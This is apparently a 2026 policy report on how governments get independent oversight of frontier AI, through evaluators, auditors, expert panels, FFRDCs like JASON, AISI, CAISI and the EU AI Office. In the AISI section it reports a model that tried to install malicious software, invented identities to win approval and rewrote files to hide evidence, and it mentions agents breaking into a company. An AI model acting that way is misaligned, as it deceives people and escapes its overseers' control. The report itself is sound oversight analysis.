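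Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

Anthropic chose METR, and no American law would stop the company from ending the arrangement. It could also gradually narrow METR's access, perhaps by giving fewer interviews or taking longer to answer requests. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and that evaluators disclose limits on their access. The contract could also run for a fixed term and require the company to tell the government within a few days if it withdraws any access. Officials would then know when to stop relying on the evaluator's reassurance, although the company could still withdraw access.

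### Auditors that the companies choose

The White House's voluntary accord of September 2026 extends outside checks to more of the industry. Six companies signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to run safety controls and have an internal team check them. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees the results. But the government does not appoint the auditors or set a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

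Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do these audits, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from the accreditation rules she suggests, but her criticism of the accord's terms is correct.

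We have good evidence that auditors can misreport their findings when companies choose and pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

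A government could copy much of this for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and an agency would use it to choose and pay an evaluator for each company. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because pollutants in chimney smoke have a definite concentration, but two competent teams can disagree about how dangerous a model is. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified evaluators, and there are few now.

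California's AB 1405, as passed by the state Assembly in 2025, would require anyone who audits AI systems to satisfy state law to enrol with a state agency, which would publish the register and take complaints about misconduct. This would make it easier to find auditors and identify bad ones. But because SB 53 does not require outside audits, the register would not by itself give any auditor access to a frontier developer.

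Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for much more than the accord provides. In June, he called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, The Decoder reports. Under such a law, a company could still dispute its evaluator's findings, but it could not release an untested model.

### Three panels with different powers

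Expert panels usually have more members and a broader subject than evaluation teams. Three panels now advise governments on frontier AI, and their rules differ considerably.

| | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 60 | Over 100 contributors | 40 |
| Who chooses them | European Commission | The chair; governments nominate an advisory panel | UN General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
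| Who is excluded | Anyone who is not independent of AI providers | Nobody, by law | UN staff, and more than two people from one country or employer |
| What they must declare | Their interests, in public | Nothing, by law | Possible conflicts of interest |
| Can it get company data? | It can ask the Commission to demand it | Only what companies volunteer | Only what companies volunteer |

The EU panel has the strictest rule on independence. The AI Act requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A recent employee who had sold her shares might qualify, but no one still at a frontier developer could, including company leaders like those on PCAST, the US president's science council. The panel therefore gives up the most current knowledge, but companies have less chance to influence its advice.

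The panel can use the law to make up for part of this loss. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from the developer. The Commission may then evaluate the model itself and appoint members of the panel to help. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. The panel cannot force the Commission to act, so it could still fail to get the data if the Commission is cautious.

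The International AI Safety Report has no statutory basis. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, chairs it, and Britain's AISI provides the secretariat. Company staff may comment on drafts, which helps correct technical errors but also lets them argue for softer wording. The report is a good guide for officials to which claims have solid evidence, but it can't settle a question about an unreleased model if the evidence is inside a company.

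People who work for AI companies can serve on the UN panel. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can come from the same employer, which stops a single developer from filling the panel with its staff. The panel also limits how many members can share a nationality. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a panel chosen only for experience would contain few people from anywhere else. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a risk but not tell governments which law to pass. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, so it is less likely to press American companies to cooperate.

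### Donors with views of their own

Many independent groups avoid taking money from AI companies by relying on philanthropists, some of whom have strong opinions about AI. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It has long argued that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. It has supported Redwood Research, and it used to employ Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

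This could affect which questions seem urgent to the people involved, though it doesn't cast doubt on the number of agents that took part. A donor that can choose researchers who already share its concerns doesn't need to tell them what to conclude. Those researchers may be right, but an official who consults five groups with the same main donor isn't getting five independent opinions.

Donors can also have financial interests in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given money to AI safety groups for many years and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A nonprofit that takes his money can truthfully say that no AI company pays it, even though one of its donors invested early in a frontier developer. A declaration of interests that covers only company funding would not reveal that investment.

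Philanthropists also pay for staff inside government. In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows do not report to the donor, but critics complained that they drew attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and toward distant catastrophes. Defenders could reply that few other people in Congress understood AI.

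Other foundations have different priorities. In October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation, Omidyar Network and eight others announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on issues such as jobs, education and democracy. An official who consults groups from both networks will probably hear about a wider range of problems.

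## JASON and federally funded research centers

The US government once struggled to find independent advice on nuclear weapons and missiles because most people who understood them worked on the programmes that built them. It turned partly to JASON and to federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances who choose their own members and study technical questions for the government. An FFRDC is a permanent research body that a university, nonprofit or company runs under a long-term government contract. The government funds both, so neither needs a frontier AI developer's goodwill to stay open.

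### How JASON works

About 20 physicists founded JASON in January 1960, after the Soviet Union's Sputnik satellite alarmed the American government. The group has always chosen its own members (Finkbeiner, 2011, *JASON past, present, and future*), and a steering committee decides who joins (SNAC, *JASON Defense Advisory Group*). Most members are professors who keep their university posts, and all have top-secret clearances. They can stay as long as they like, so the group remembers what agencies tried decades ago.

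A study begins with a question from an agency, which JASON insists must be specific and answerable. According to Lobner (2019), the agency pays through a task order, a separate job under the contract that the nonprofit MITRE holds to manage the group. Members spend up to six weeks of the summer in La Jolla, California, where they argue over the problem and write a report based on equations and scientific first principles. When Finkbeiner wrote, half to three-quarters of the studies were classified.

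JASON does not advise on policy. An agency could ask it whether inspectors can tell from a data centre's power use that a company is training a large model there, but not whether Congress should forbid the training.

In 2004 JASON members earned $850 a day, or about $25,000 for a full summer, and Finkbeiner says they could have made ten times as much consulting for industry. They therefore have little financial reason to please a sponsor. In about 2002, DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, told JASON to accept three new members. JASON refused, although DARPA provided nearly half its budget. JASON's members could take that risk because they had secure jobs elsewhere. DARPA stopped funding the group, and a more senior Pentagon office then took over.

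Outsiders have more trouble checking JASON members' other interests because only the chair and vice-chair publicly acknowledge that they belong, according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*. The agency might know if a member also consulted for OpenAI, but readers of the report would not.

Nobody can say how often JASON's reports change decisions, since the group does not track the results and many reports stay secret. Finkbeiner gives two clear cases where they did. The Pentagon dropped an army rail gun after JASON found that making it small enough for a tank would take too many unlikely technical breakthroughs. The more important case came in 1995, when the Clinton administration was considering a complete ban on nuclear tests. JASON concluded that the United States could judge its weapons reliable without exploding any, which allowed Clinton to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

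The professors reached that conclusion with co-authors who included veterans of the weapons laboratories, such as Seymour Sack, who had designed warheads at Lawrence Livermore. The government also owned the test data, so the group needed only a clearance to see it.

### The cancelled contract and JASON's position in 2026

On 28 March 2019, three days before MITRE's contract ran out, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for the next one. It said it no longer needed the advice, but JASON's chair, Russell Hemley, replied that other agencies did, according to International Business Times. Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), publicized the decision in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019). He suspected a wider effort to limit independent scientific advice, but the Pentagon's brief explanation makes that hard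 to confirm.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, kept JASON going by giving MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies, Exchange Monitor reported. It later extended the contract. Congress then told the Pentagon to keep consulting the group. When the Pentagon requested no money to do so, the House added $3 million for overhead, according to FAS. JASON survived because it had more than one customer and support in Congress. A body that advised only one AI office might not have survived in the same position.

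JASON was still operating in 2026. Federal contract data copied by HigherGov (2026) shows an order worth up to $7.0 million for MITRE to support the group from March 2026 to February 2027. In May the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to manage JASON after 27 August, when MITRE's main contract expired. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* describes a group of about 70 scholars that meets at least four times a year. The Pentagon planned to consider only federally funded research and development centres and similar university centres, citing the need for unbiased research.

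### What JASON told the Pentagon about AI

In January 2017, JASON published *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. The Pentagon had asked JASON to explain recent advances in AI and how they might relate to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could do any task a person can. Almost ten years later, we can check how well the report has held up.

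The JASON report's account of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, holds up well. It called the method a tipping point for AI but warned that it was weak on reliability, accountability and resistance to attack. JASON's explanation was that a trained network approximates a mathematical function with perhaps millions of dimensions, and people have very little intuition about where such a function will go wrong. According to FAS, the report called the lack of a way to validate these systems a potential roadblock to military use. Developers still have not solved this problem.

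JASON also gave sensible practical advice. It recommended that the Pentagon keep its own group of knowledgeable people to follow the field, and give researchers shared access to large computers. The report discussed attention networks under the heading of technological surprise. Five months later, Google researchers published the transformer, a design based on attention that made today's language models possible.

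JASON did much worse on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI and thought the new methods might affect AGI only modestly. It advised the Pentagon to keep its investment in AGI modest because the area was not advancing rapidly. It also reported that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed".

Deep learning then produced models that could write, program, reason about pictures and work through long tasks. The report had said that no machine at the time could discuss whether a passer-by in a street photograph would tip a musician, a question that ordinary chatbots now handle easily. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents pursued a shared aim long enough to break into another company. People still argue over whether such systems count as AGI, but the advice to treat general AI as a slow-moving part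 of the field looks badly wrong.

JASON did write that enough data about human behaviour might one day let deep learning discuss the musician. It had identified something close to the right mechanism but gave it too little weight. "No present signs" was also a claim about 2017, which is easier to defend than Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*.

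JASON was too optimistic about self-driving cars. It said that policy limited them more than technology did, but companies spent years after 2017 trying to make them safe enough for ordinary streets. In another passage, quoted by Motherboard, JASON said the cars' performance was only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions.

JASON's distance from the companies probably explains part of its failure on AGI. The briefings it received were all unclassified, and most came from academics. To support its view, JASON quoted a Stanford-organised panel of prominent AI researchers that had found no imminent threat, but both panels learned from the same community and could easily have shared its mistakes.

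But company experts might not have helped much. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had long thought human-level AI quite likely by 2028. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. An official who asked both would have learned of a disagreement that the report didn't convey, but she would still have had to choose between them.

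JASON had no product to sell, and it got the engineering right by reasoning from first principles. But one of its forecasts, which depended on what would happen when companies made their models much larger, was wrong. Independence protects advice from bias but does not provide missing information. For nuclear weapons, the government could provide that information by granting advisers a clearance. A clearance does not give them access to OpenAI's files, because the company owns those secrets.

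In the defence bill of December 2025, Congress later directed a Pentagon steering committee to analyse technologies that could lead to AGI, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

### The rules for a permanent research center

JASON's members go home at the end of the summer. A government that wants outside experts to work on a problem all year can use a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The United States has about 40 of them. Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, governs these centers. A rewrite, *FAR Part 35* (2025), moves the rule to a new subpart.

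CustomsMobile's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2026) says an FFRDC should meet a special long-term need that neither the agency's staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. In return, the centre gets more access than a normal contractor to the government's data, staff and buildings. It may also see confidential data from the government's suppliers.

The centre must act in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and tell its sponsor (the agency that funds and oversees it) about all its affairs. It may not compete with ordinary companies for federal contracts. A frontier developer could therefore have less to fear from showing a new model to the centre, which can't sell a rival one.

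An agreement with the sponsor lasts up to five years and can be renewed after a review, and some relationships have lasted for generations. The regulation encourages long relationships because they help a centre attract good staff and learn what its sponsor needs.

FFRDC researchers are not civil servants, so federal salary scales do not apply to them. The government will cover at most roughly $650,000 a year of one contractor employee's pay. That limit is about three times the top of the ordinary civil-service scale, but less than half of OpenAI's average stock-based pay. Few FFRDC researchers earn close to it.

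The criminal conflict-of-interest law (section 208) and the lobbying bans for former officials don't normally apply to FFRDC researchers either. A researcher who tested an Anthropic model while owning Anthropic shares would probably break her employer's policy or its government contract, but not section 208. A government that set up an AI centre of this kind would therefore have to write limits on shares and later jobs into the contract, or its safeguards could be weaker than those for its own staff.

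### Four operators and their work on AI

| Operator | Main government customers | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Defence and homeland security | Studies of military AI and AGI |
| MITRE | Defence, aviation, cybersecurity and others | A catalogue of attacks on AI systems; shared computers for agencies |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | Defence and the White House science office | Technical studies and testing of military systems |
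| Operators of the Energy Department laboratories | Energy Department, including the NNSA | Tests of nuclear risk; scientific computing |

The first three are nonprofits that each run more than one FFRDC. Universities, nonprofits and companies run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories.

RAND's recent advice on AGI is very different from JASON's. Jim Mitre of RAND (his surname's resemblance to the MITRE Corporation is a coincidence) told the Senate in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that the government should plan for a loss of control over AI and for a Chinese technological surprise. He also wanted officials to experiment with the technology on adequate computers. A permanent staff could revise its views as the models changed, whereas a JASON summer study is final once delivered.

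The nuclear laboratories can also offer secret knowledge that AI developers lack. Since 2024, NNSA specialists have worked with Anthropic to test whether its models reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Anthropic can't lawfully see the secret designs needed to check the models' answers, so it has a reason to give the government access to its models. But this advantage applies to only a few subjects. Weapons laboratories have no comparable secret knowledge about how to stop a model from deceiving its testers.

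### Who pays, and what that does to the advice

Critics object first that an FFRDC can hardly risk offending its sponsor. Congress, for example, ordered an outside assessment of the Pentagon's AI work, and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), one of its main subjects, paid RAND to do it. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020) drew on interviews with government, academic and industry experts, case studies and a review of the Pentagon's investments.

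Some of the findings were unflattering. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021) told the JAIC to write a five-year plan with measurable goals and recommended regular reviews of the Pentagon's AI spending. RAND also published its advice, which made it harder to suppress. But an office can accept a recommendation to plan better without much embarrassment, so this advice tested RAND's independence less than a recommendation to close the office would have.

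Long contracts are supposed to make such findings safer, and working for several sponsors also helps, but neither fully protects a centre. In spring 2025, MITRE announced 442 layoffs in Virginia after the government cancelled more than $28 million of its contracts. There is no sign that the cancellations were punishment for unwelcome advice, but staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may be more hesitant to give it.

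Outside funding can reduce that dependence, but it may create another. Politico reported in 2023 that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND therefore shares a donor with some of the safety nonprofits that an official might use to check its warnings. RAND says it discloses who funds its published research and screens projects for conflicts, as Mitre told the Senate. In December 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, left the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board to avoid a possible conflict with RAND's policy work.

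Such policies work only if senior people follow them. In 2006 Dennis Blair resigned as president of the Institute for Defense Analyses after reports that he sat on the board of a supplier to the F-22 fighter program. The institute had been studying how the Pentagon should buy the aircraft. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Blair had broken the institute's conflict-of-interest rules but had not influenced the study.

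The Energy Department's laboratories face a newer difficulty because they use the companies' products. Los Alamos agreed in January 2025 to run OpenAI models on one of its supercomputers. That December, the department signed AI research agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These arrangements give laboratory staff useful experience, but they could also make a director reluctant to publish a harsh report on a model that many of the laboratory's scientists rely on.

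Cost is another common complaint, particularly from companies that would like to do the work themselves. Without a competitor, a centre has less reason to save money. The sponsor has to review the centre's costs and performance before renewing an agreement, and it can look for another operator. Caltech has run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA since 1958, but NASA has opened a competition to run it, as the agency's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Competitive Procurement* shows. The Energy Department also put its contract for the Jefferson Laboratory out to competition in 2025, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Contract Opportunities Notices*. Such competitions may lower costs, but they also reduce the security that was meant to keep the centres' staff independent.

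Centres also tend to drift from their original purpose. RAND started with air power and MITRE with air-defence computers, and both now study subjects far removed from those. That flexibility has been useful because it let them take up AI. The regulation is meant to limit this drift by requiring all work to fit the centre's mission or special skills. An AI centre could easily drift from testing models towards building AI tools for agencies, because agencies satisfied with those tools will probably defend its budget more eagerly than a developer whose model has failed its tests.

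### What a center for frontier AI would need

Most proposals build on existing institutions. A 2024 Senate bill would have given the Energy Department $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop AI at its laboratories. The 2025 bill that would let officials request a developer's code, data and models would also place the testing in that department. In 2023, a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years for shared research computers, to be run by an independent organisation outside government.

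Using an existing laboratory would save time. NIST, the standards agency that now houses the government's AI testing centre, took about a year and a half to set up an FFRDC for cybersecurity, from the first public notice in 2013 to the contract with MITRE. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 20-fold in that time.

The cost of computing depends on whether the centre tests models or trains them. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of AI models, so 20 similar investigations a year would cost $8 million. If the centre also employed 100 researchers at an average cost of $500,000 each, it would need about $58 million a year, excluding any computers it bought. That is almost six times the budget of the US government's testing centre, but less than that of Britain's AISI.

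Training a leading model is far more expensive. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an FFRDC, reported in 2019 that private companies were already spending much more on AI research than the defence, intelligence and homeland security agencies. The cost of a leading model is growing about 3.5-fold a year, so a centre with a fixed budget that could afford one in its first year could pay for only about a twelfth of one two years later.

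The Energy Department's laboratories come closest to having the computers needed to train frontier models. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, cost about $600 million and has roughly 44,000 specialised processors. But it exists mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and AI researchers would have to compete for time on it. A centre could instead train smaller models to study how dangerous behaviour develops. Its staff would learn a great deal, but not everything they could learn from a frontier training run.

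Better pay would help an FFRDC recruit. An engineer who won't join the government's testing centre for $200,000 might accept $500,000 from an FFRDC, especially if she could publish her work and train models of her own. The FFRDC could also lend her to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. But if the country has only a few hundred people with the right frontier experience, higher pay would mostly affect where they work. There would be more of them only if the FFRDC could train new ones.

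FFRDC status would not give the centre access to an unreleased model. The right to see suppliers' data covers what companies provide to the government, and a developer does not have to provide a model it has never sold to anyone. Congress could require access by law. Otherwise, agencies could refuse to buy from developers that kept the centre out, but a company that earns most of its money from other customers might accept losing those sales. The centre would also need to store the models very securely, since a single theft could expose several companies' work.

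A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) could ease the shortage of computing power and of well-paid public-interest jobs, but it would not fix the shortage of information from companies. The government would also still need its own experts. The regulation requires an agency to have enough expertise to judge an FFRDC's work objectively before setting one up, so an agency that wanted a center because it had no such experts would not qualify.

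## Building technical staff inside government

A government that takes advice from research centres, auditors or companies still needs officials who can judge that advice. Officials who examine frontier models themselves need skilled colleagues, computing power, access to the models and freedom to publish what they find. A team that lacks any of these has to depend on others for it, often the companies.

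AISI in Britain, CAISI in the United States and the EU AI Office have very different strengths. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for frontier developers.

| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A few dozen at most, judging by its budget | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Money | £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised | $10 million a year | About €46.5 million to start with |
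| Technical pay | £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 job advertisements | Up to just under $200,000 on the ordinary federal scale | Roughly €4,000 to €8,000 a month for contract staff |
| Head | Henry de Zoete | Arvind Raman (acting) | Lucilla Sioli, appointed in 2024 |
| Computing | Priority use of large public computers | Little money of its own; can work with other agencies | EU supercomputers, shared with many other users |
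| Access to models | Companies' consent | Companies' consent | Legal powers over models on the EU market |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Publishing | Regular reports | Had stopped by August 2026 | Must protect companies' secrets |

### People, pay and leadership

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing the most advanced models. The October 2026 budget included an extra £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread this evenly over three years, AISI's yearly budget would rise by about 60%.

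CAISSI has much less to spend. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff more than the civil-service scale allows by adding a "technical talent allowance". In 2025 the allowance made up more than half of its top advertised package of £145,000. That is good pay for a British official but a small fraction of what OpenAI's employees receive in shares alone. AISI says it can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. The EU AI Office normally has to hire EU citizens, which excludes most people who have worked at the leading American and Chinese developers.

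AISI's senior team changed a great deal in 2026. Henry de Zoete, a technology adviser and start-up founder who helped set up the institute, became director after the interim head returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and prime minister's adviser at the end of September, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she will keep advising the government on AI safety and security, partly as AISI's vice-chair. AISI also lists Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, a former research director, among its former staff. The institute still has plenty of technical staff but has lost much of its senior experience.

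CAISI has had more trouble finding a leader. After the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns in April 2026, it gave the job to Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term. The department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*) and gave no reason, according to the Financial Express. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while also running NIST, CAISI's parent agency. By November there was still no permanent director. An acting director who also runs a much larger agency will have limited time for CAISI, and probably won't want to start a dispute with a company or the White House that a successor would have to finish.

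### What AISI found out for itself

AISI's cyber tests show what a well-staffed government team can do. AISI builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and measures how far a model can get into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

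AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, after consulting the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

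The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, while a technical fault cut short one further run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

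Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any passwords. The network had no human defenders, and OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards were off. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could break in from outside or whether a security team would catch them. It is much better evidence of what they could do after an intruder had gained a foothold. AISI itself reported the error and plans to correct it in the next version of the test.

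AISI's experts also misjudged how long the test would last, even though they see more unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies. A government with its own testers can find out sooner that it was mistaken, but it can't count on them to predict the next six months.

Even so, the government learned things that a company's own report might not have included. AISI chose the question and built the test, so OpenAI could not pick an easier one. Government cyber specialists then used the result to advise organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

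A team that watches a model closely may also see behaviour it wasn't looking for. In an earlier test, a Mythos model tried to install malicious software and invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. It then rewrote files to hide the evidence, although nobody had told it to do any of this. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. A tester who checked only whether the model had finished its task could have missed this behaviour.

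Some of the useful work done by the AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't require the companies' permission. AISI compared models that anyone can download with the best closed ones, and found that two recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It says the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. When a company restricts a dangerous model, a minister can use these figures to estimate how long it will be before anyone can download a similar one.

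AISI also advises the prime minister. In late November it wrote to Andy Burnham that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though this was "highly uncertain". He quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, as The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI also wrote that AI systems that improve themselves without human help had come much closer in recent months. It can test finished models but can't watch a developer's engineers at work, so its warning about self-improvement presumably relied heavily on what the companies had published or told it.

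### What still depended on consent

The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so AISI needed OpenAI's agreement to run the Zero Energy test on a version with the safeguards disabled. AISI has not yet run the test on other companies' latest models, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Google's or Anthropic's.

Governments can test cars more easily than AI models. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with the US government's crash tests, in which officials drive cars into walls and publish the results. Those officials can buy the same cars as any other customer. AI testers can also buy access to a released model, but by then criminals can too, and the testers will learn more about the model's safeguards than about what it could do without them.

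AISI can easily lose its access to models. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, although similar American bodies had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. De Zoete told MPs that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

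The American government may have restricted AISI's access further. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had examined them. An unnamed senior US official defended the request as normal policy for models made by American companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

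More money would not have solved this problem, because AISI already had the staff, the computers and the test. A decision in San Francisco or Washington could still leave it with nothing to examine. Britain has begun to rely a little less on goodwill. It plans to amend its cyber security bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. That would give officials more information after something had gone wrong, but no right to test a model beforehand.

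CAISSI also relies on agreements with developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Being American protects it from the kind of request that apparently held AISI back. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June during a dispute involving the company and the Pentagon. Developers might reasonably wonder whether what they show CAISSI's scientists could be used against them in a future dispute.

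### What the EU can demand

Since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the EU AI Office has not needed a developer's consent. An investigation could go as follows:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents or other information. An incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine.
2. If the answer does not settle whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU, officials can evaluate the model themselves. They can demand access to it, including its source code, and bring in outside experts.
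3. If they find a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict the model or remove it from the European market.

A company with €50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to 3% of it, or €1.5 billion, for refusing the AI Office access, so refusing the AI Office would be much more expensive than refusing AISI.

These powers have gaps. They cover models on the European market much better than models a company uses only internally. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, and a company could delay a European release to avoid an early examination.

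It is too soon to say how well the powers work. They have existed for only four months, and the Act doesn't require the Commission to announce that it has asked for information or begun an evaluation. An unannounced request may have changed how a company tests its models, but outsiders wouldn't know.

The AI Office also needs staff who can use the information it receives. A developer could answer a badly worded request truthfully without revealing the result that mattered. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing and risk analysis. Outside help can fill gaps quickly, as long as the AI Office has staff who can check the work and the contractors do not also depend on the companies. The EU has strong legal powers but has had less time to build a team than Britain, which has a strong technical team without such powers.

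### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

Officials with a legal right of access to a company still have to decide how close to get to it. An official who visits once a year will miss a lot, but one who works there every day may come to see problems as the company's managers do. American nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. Most plants have at least two, who work there full-time. Federal rules require the owner to give them an office and the same access to the plant as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The owners pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget, but they can't choose their inspectors.

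The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant, because friendship and habit might gradually make them less critical. It also bars them from owning shares in companies that run nuclear plants. It publishes most of their reports, so new inspectors, local residents and journalists can look for problems that earlier inspectors missed.

These rules did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. NRC inspectors had been working at the plant while the damage grew.

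NRC managers wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for a safety inspection by the end of 2001, but they agreed to wait until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs strongly influenced this decision, though the NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. If the inspector general was right, moving the inspectors more often would not have helped, because the people who gave way to the company worked at headquarters.

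### Examiners who work at banks

Bank supervisors in the United States also place teams inside the largest firms, but even with legal powers these teams can miss serious problems. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had told them little about how fast the trades were growing. The examiners had also overlooked warning signs in the reports they did receive.

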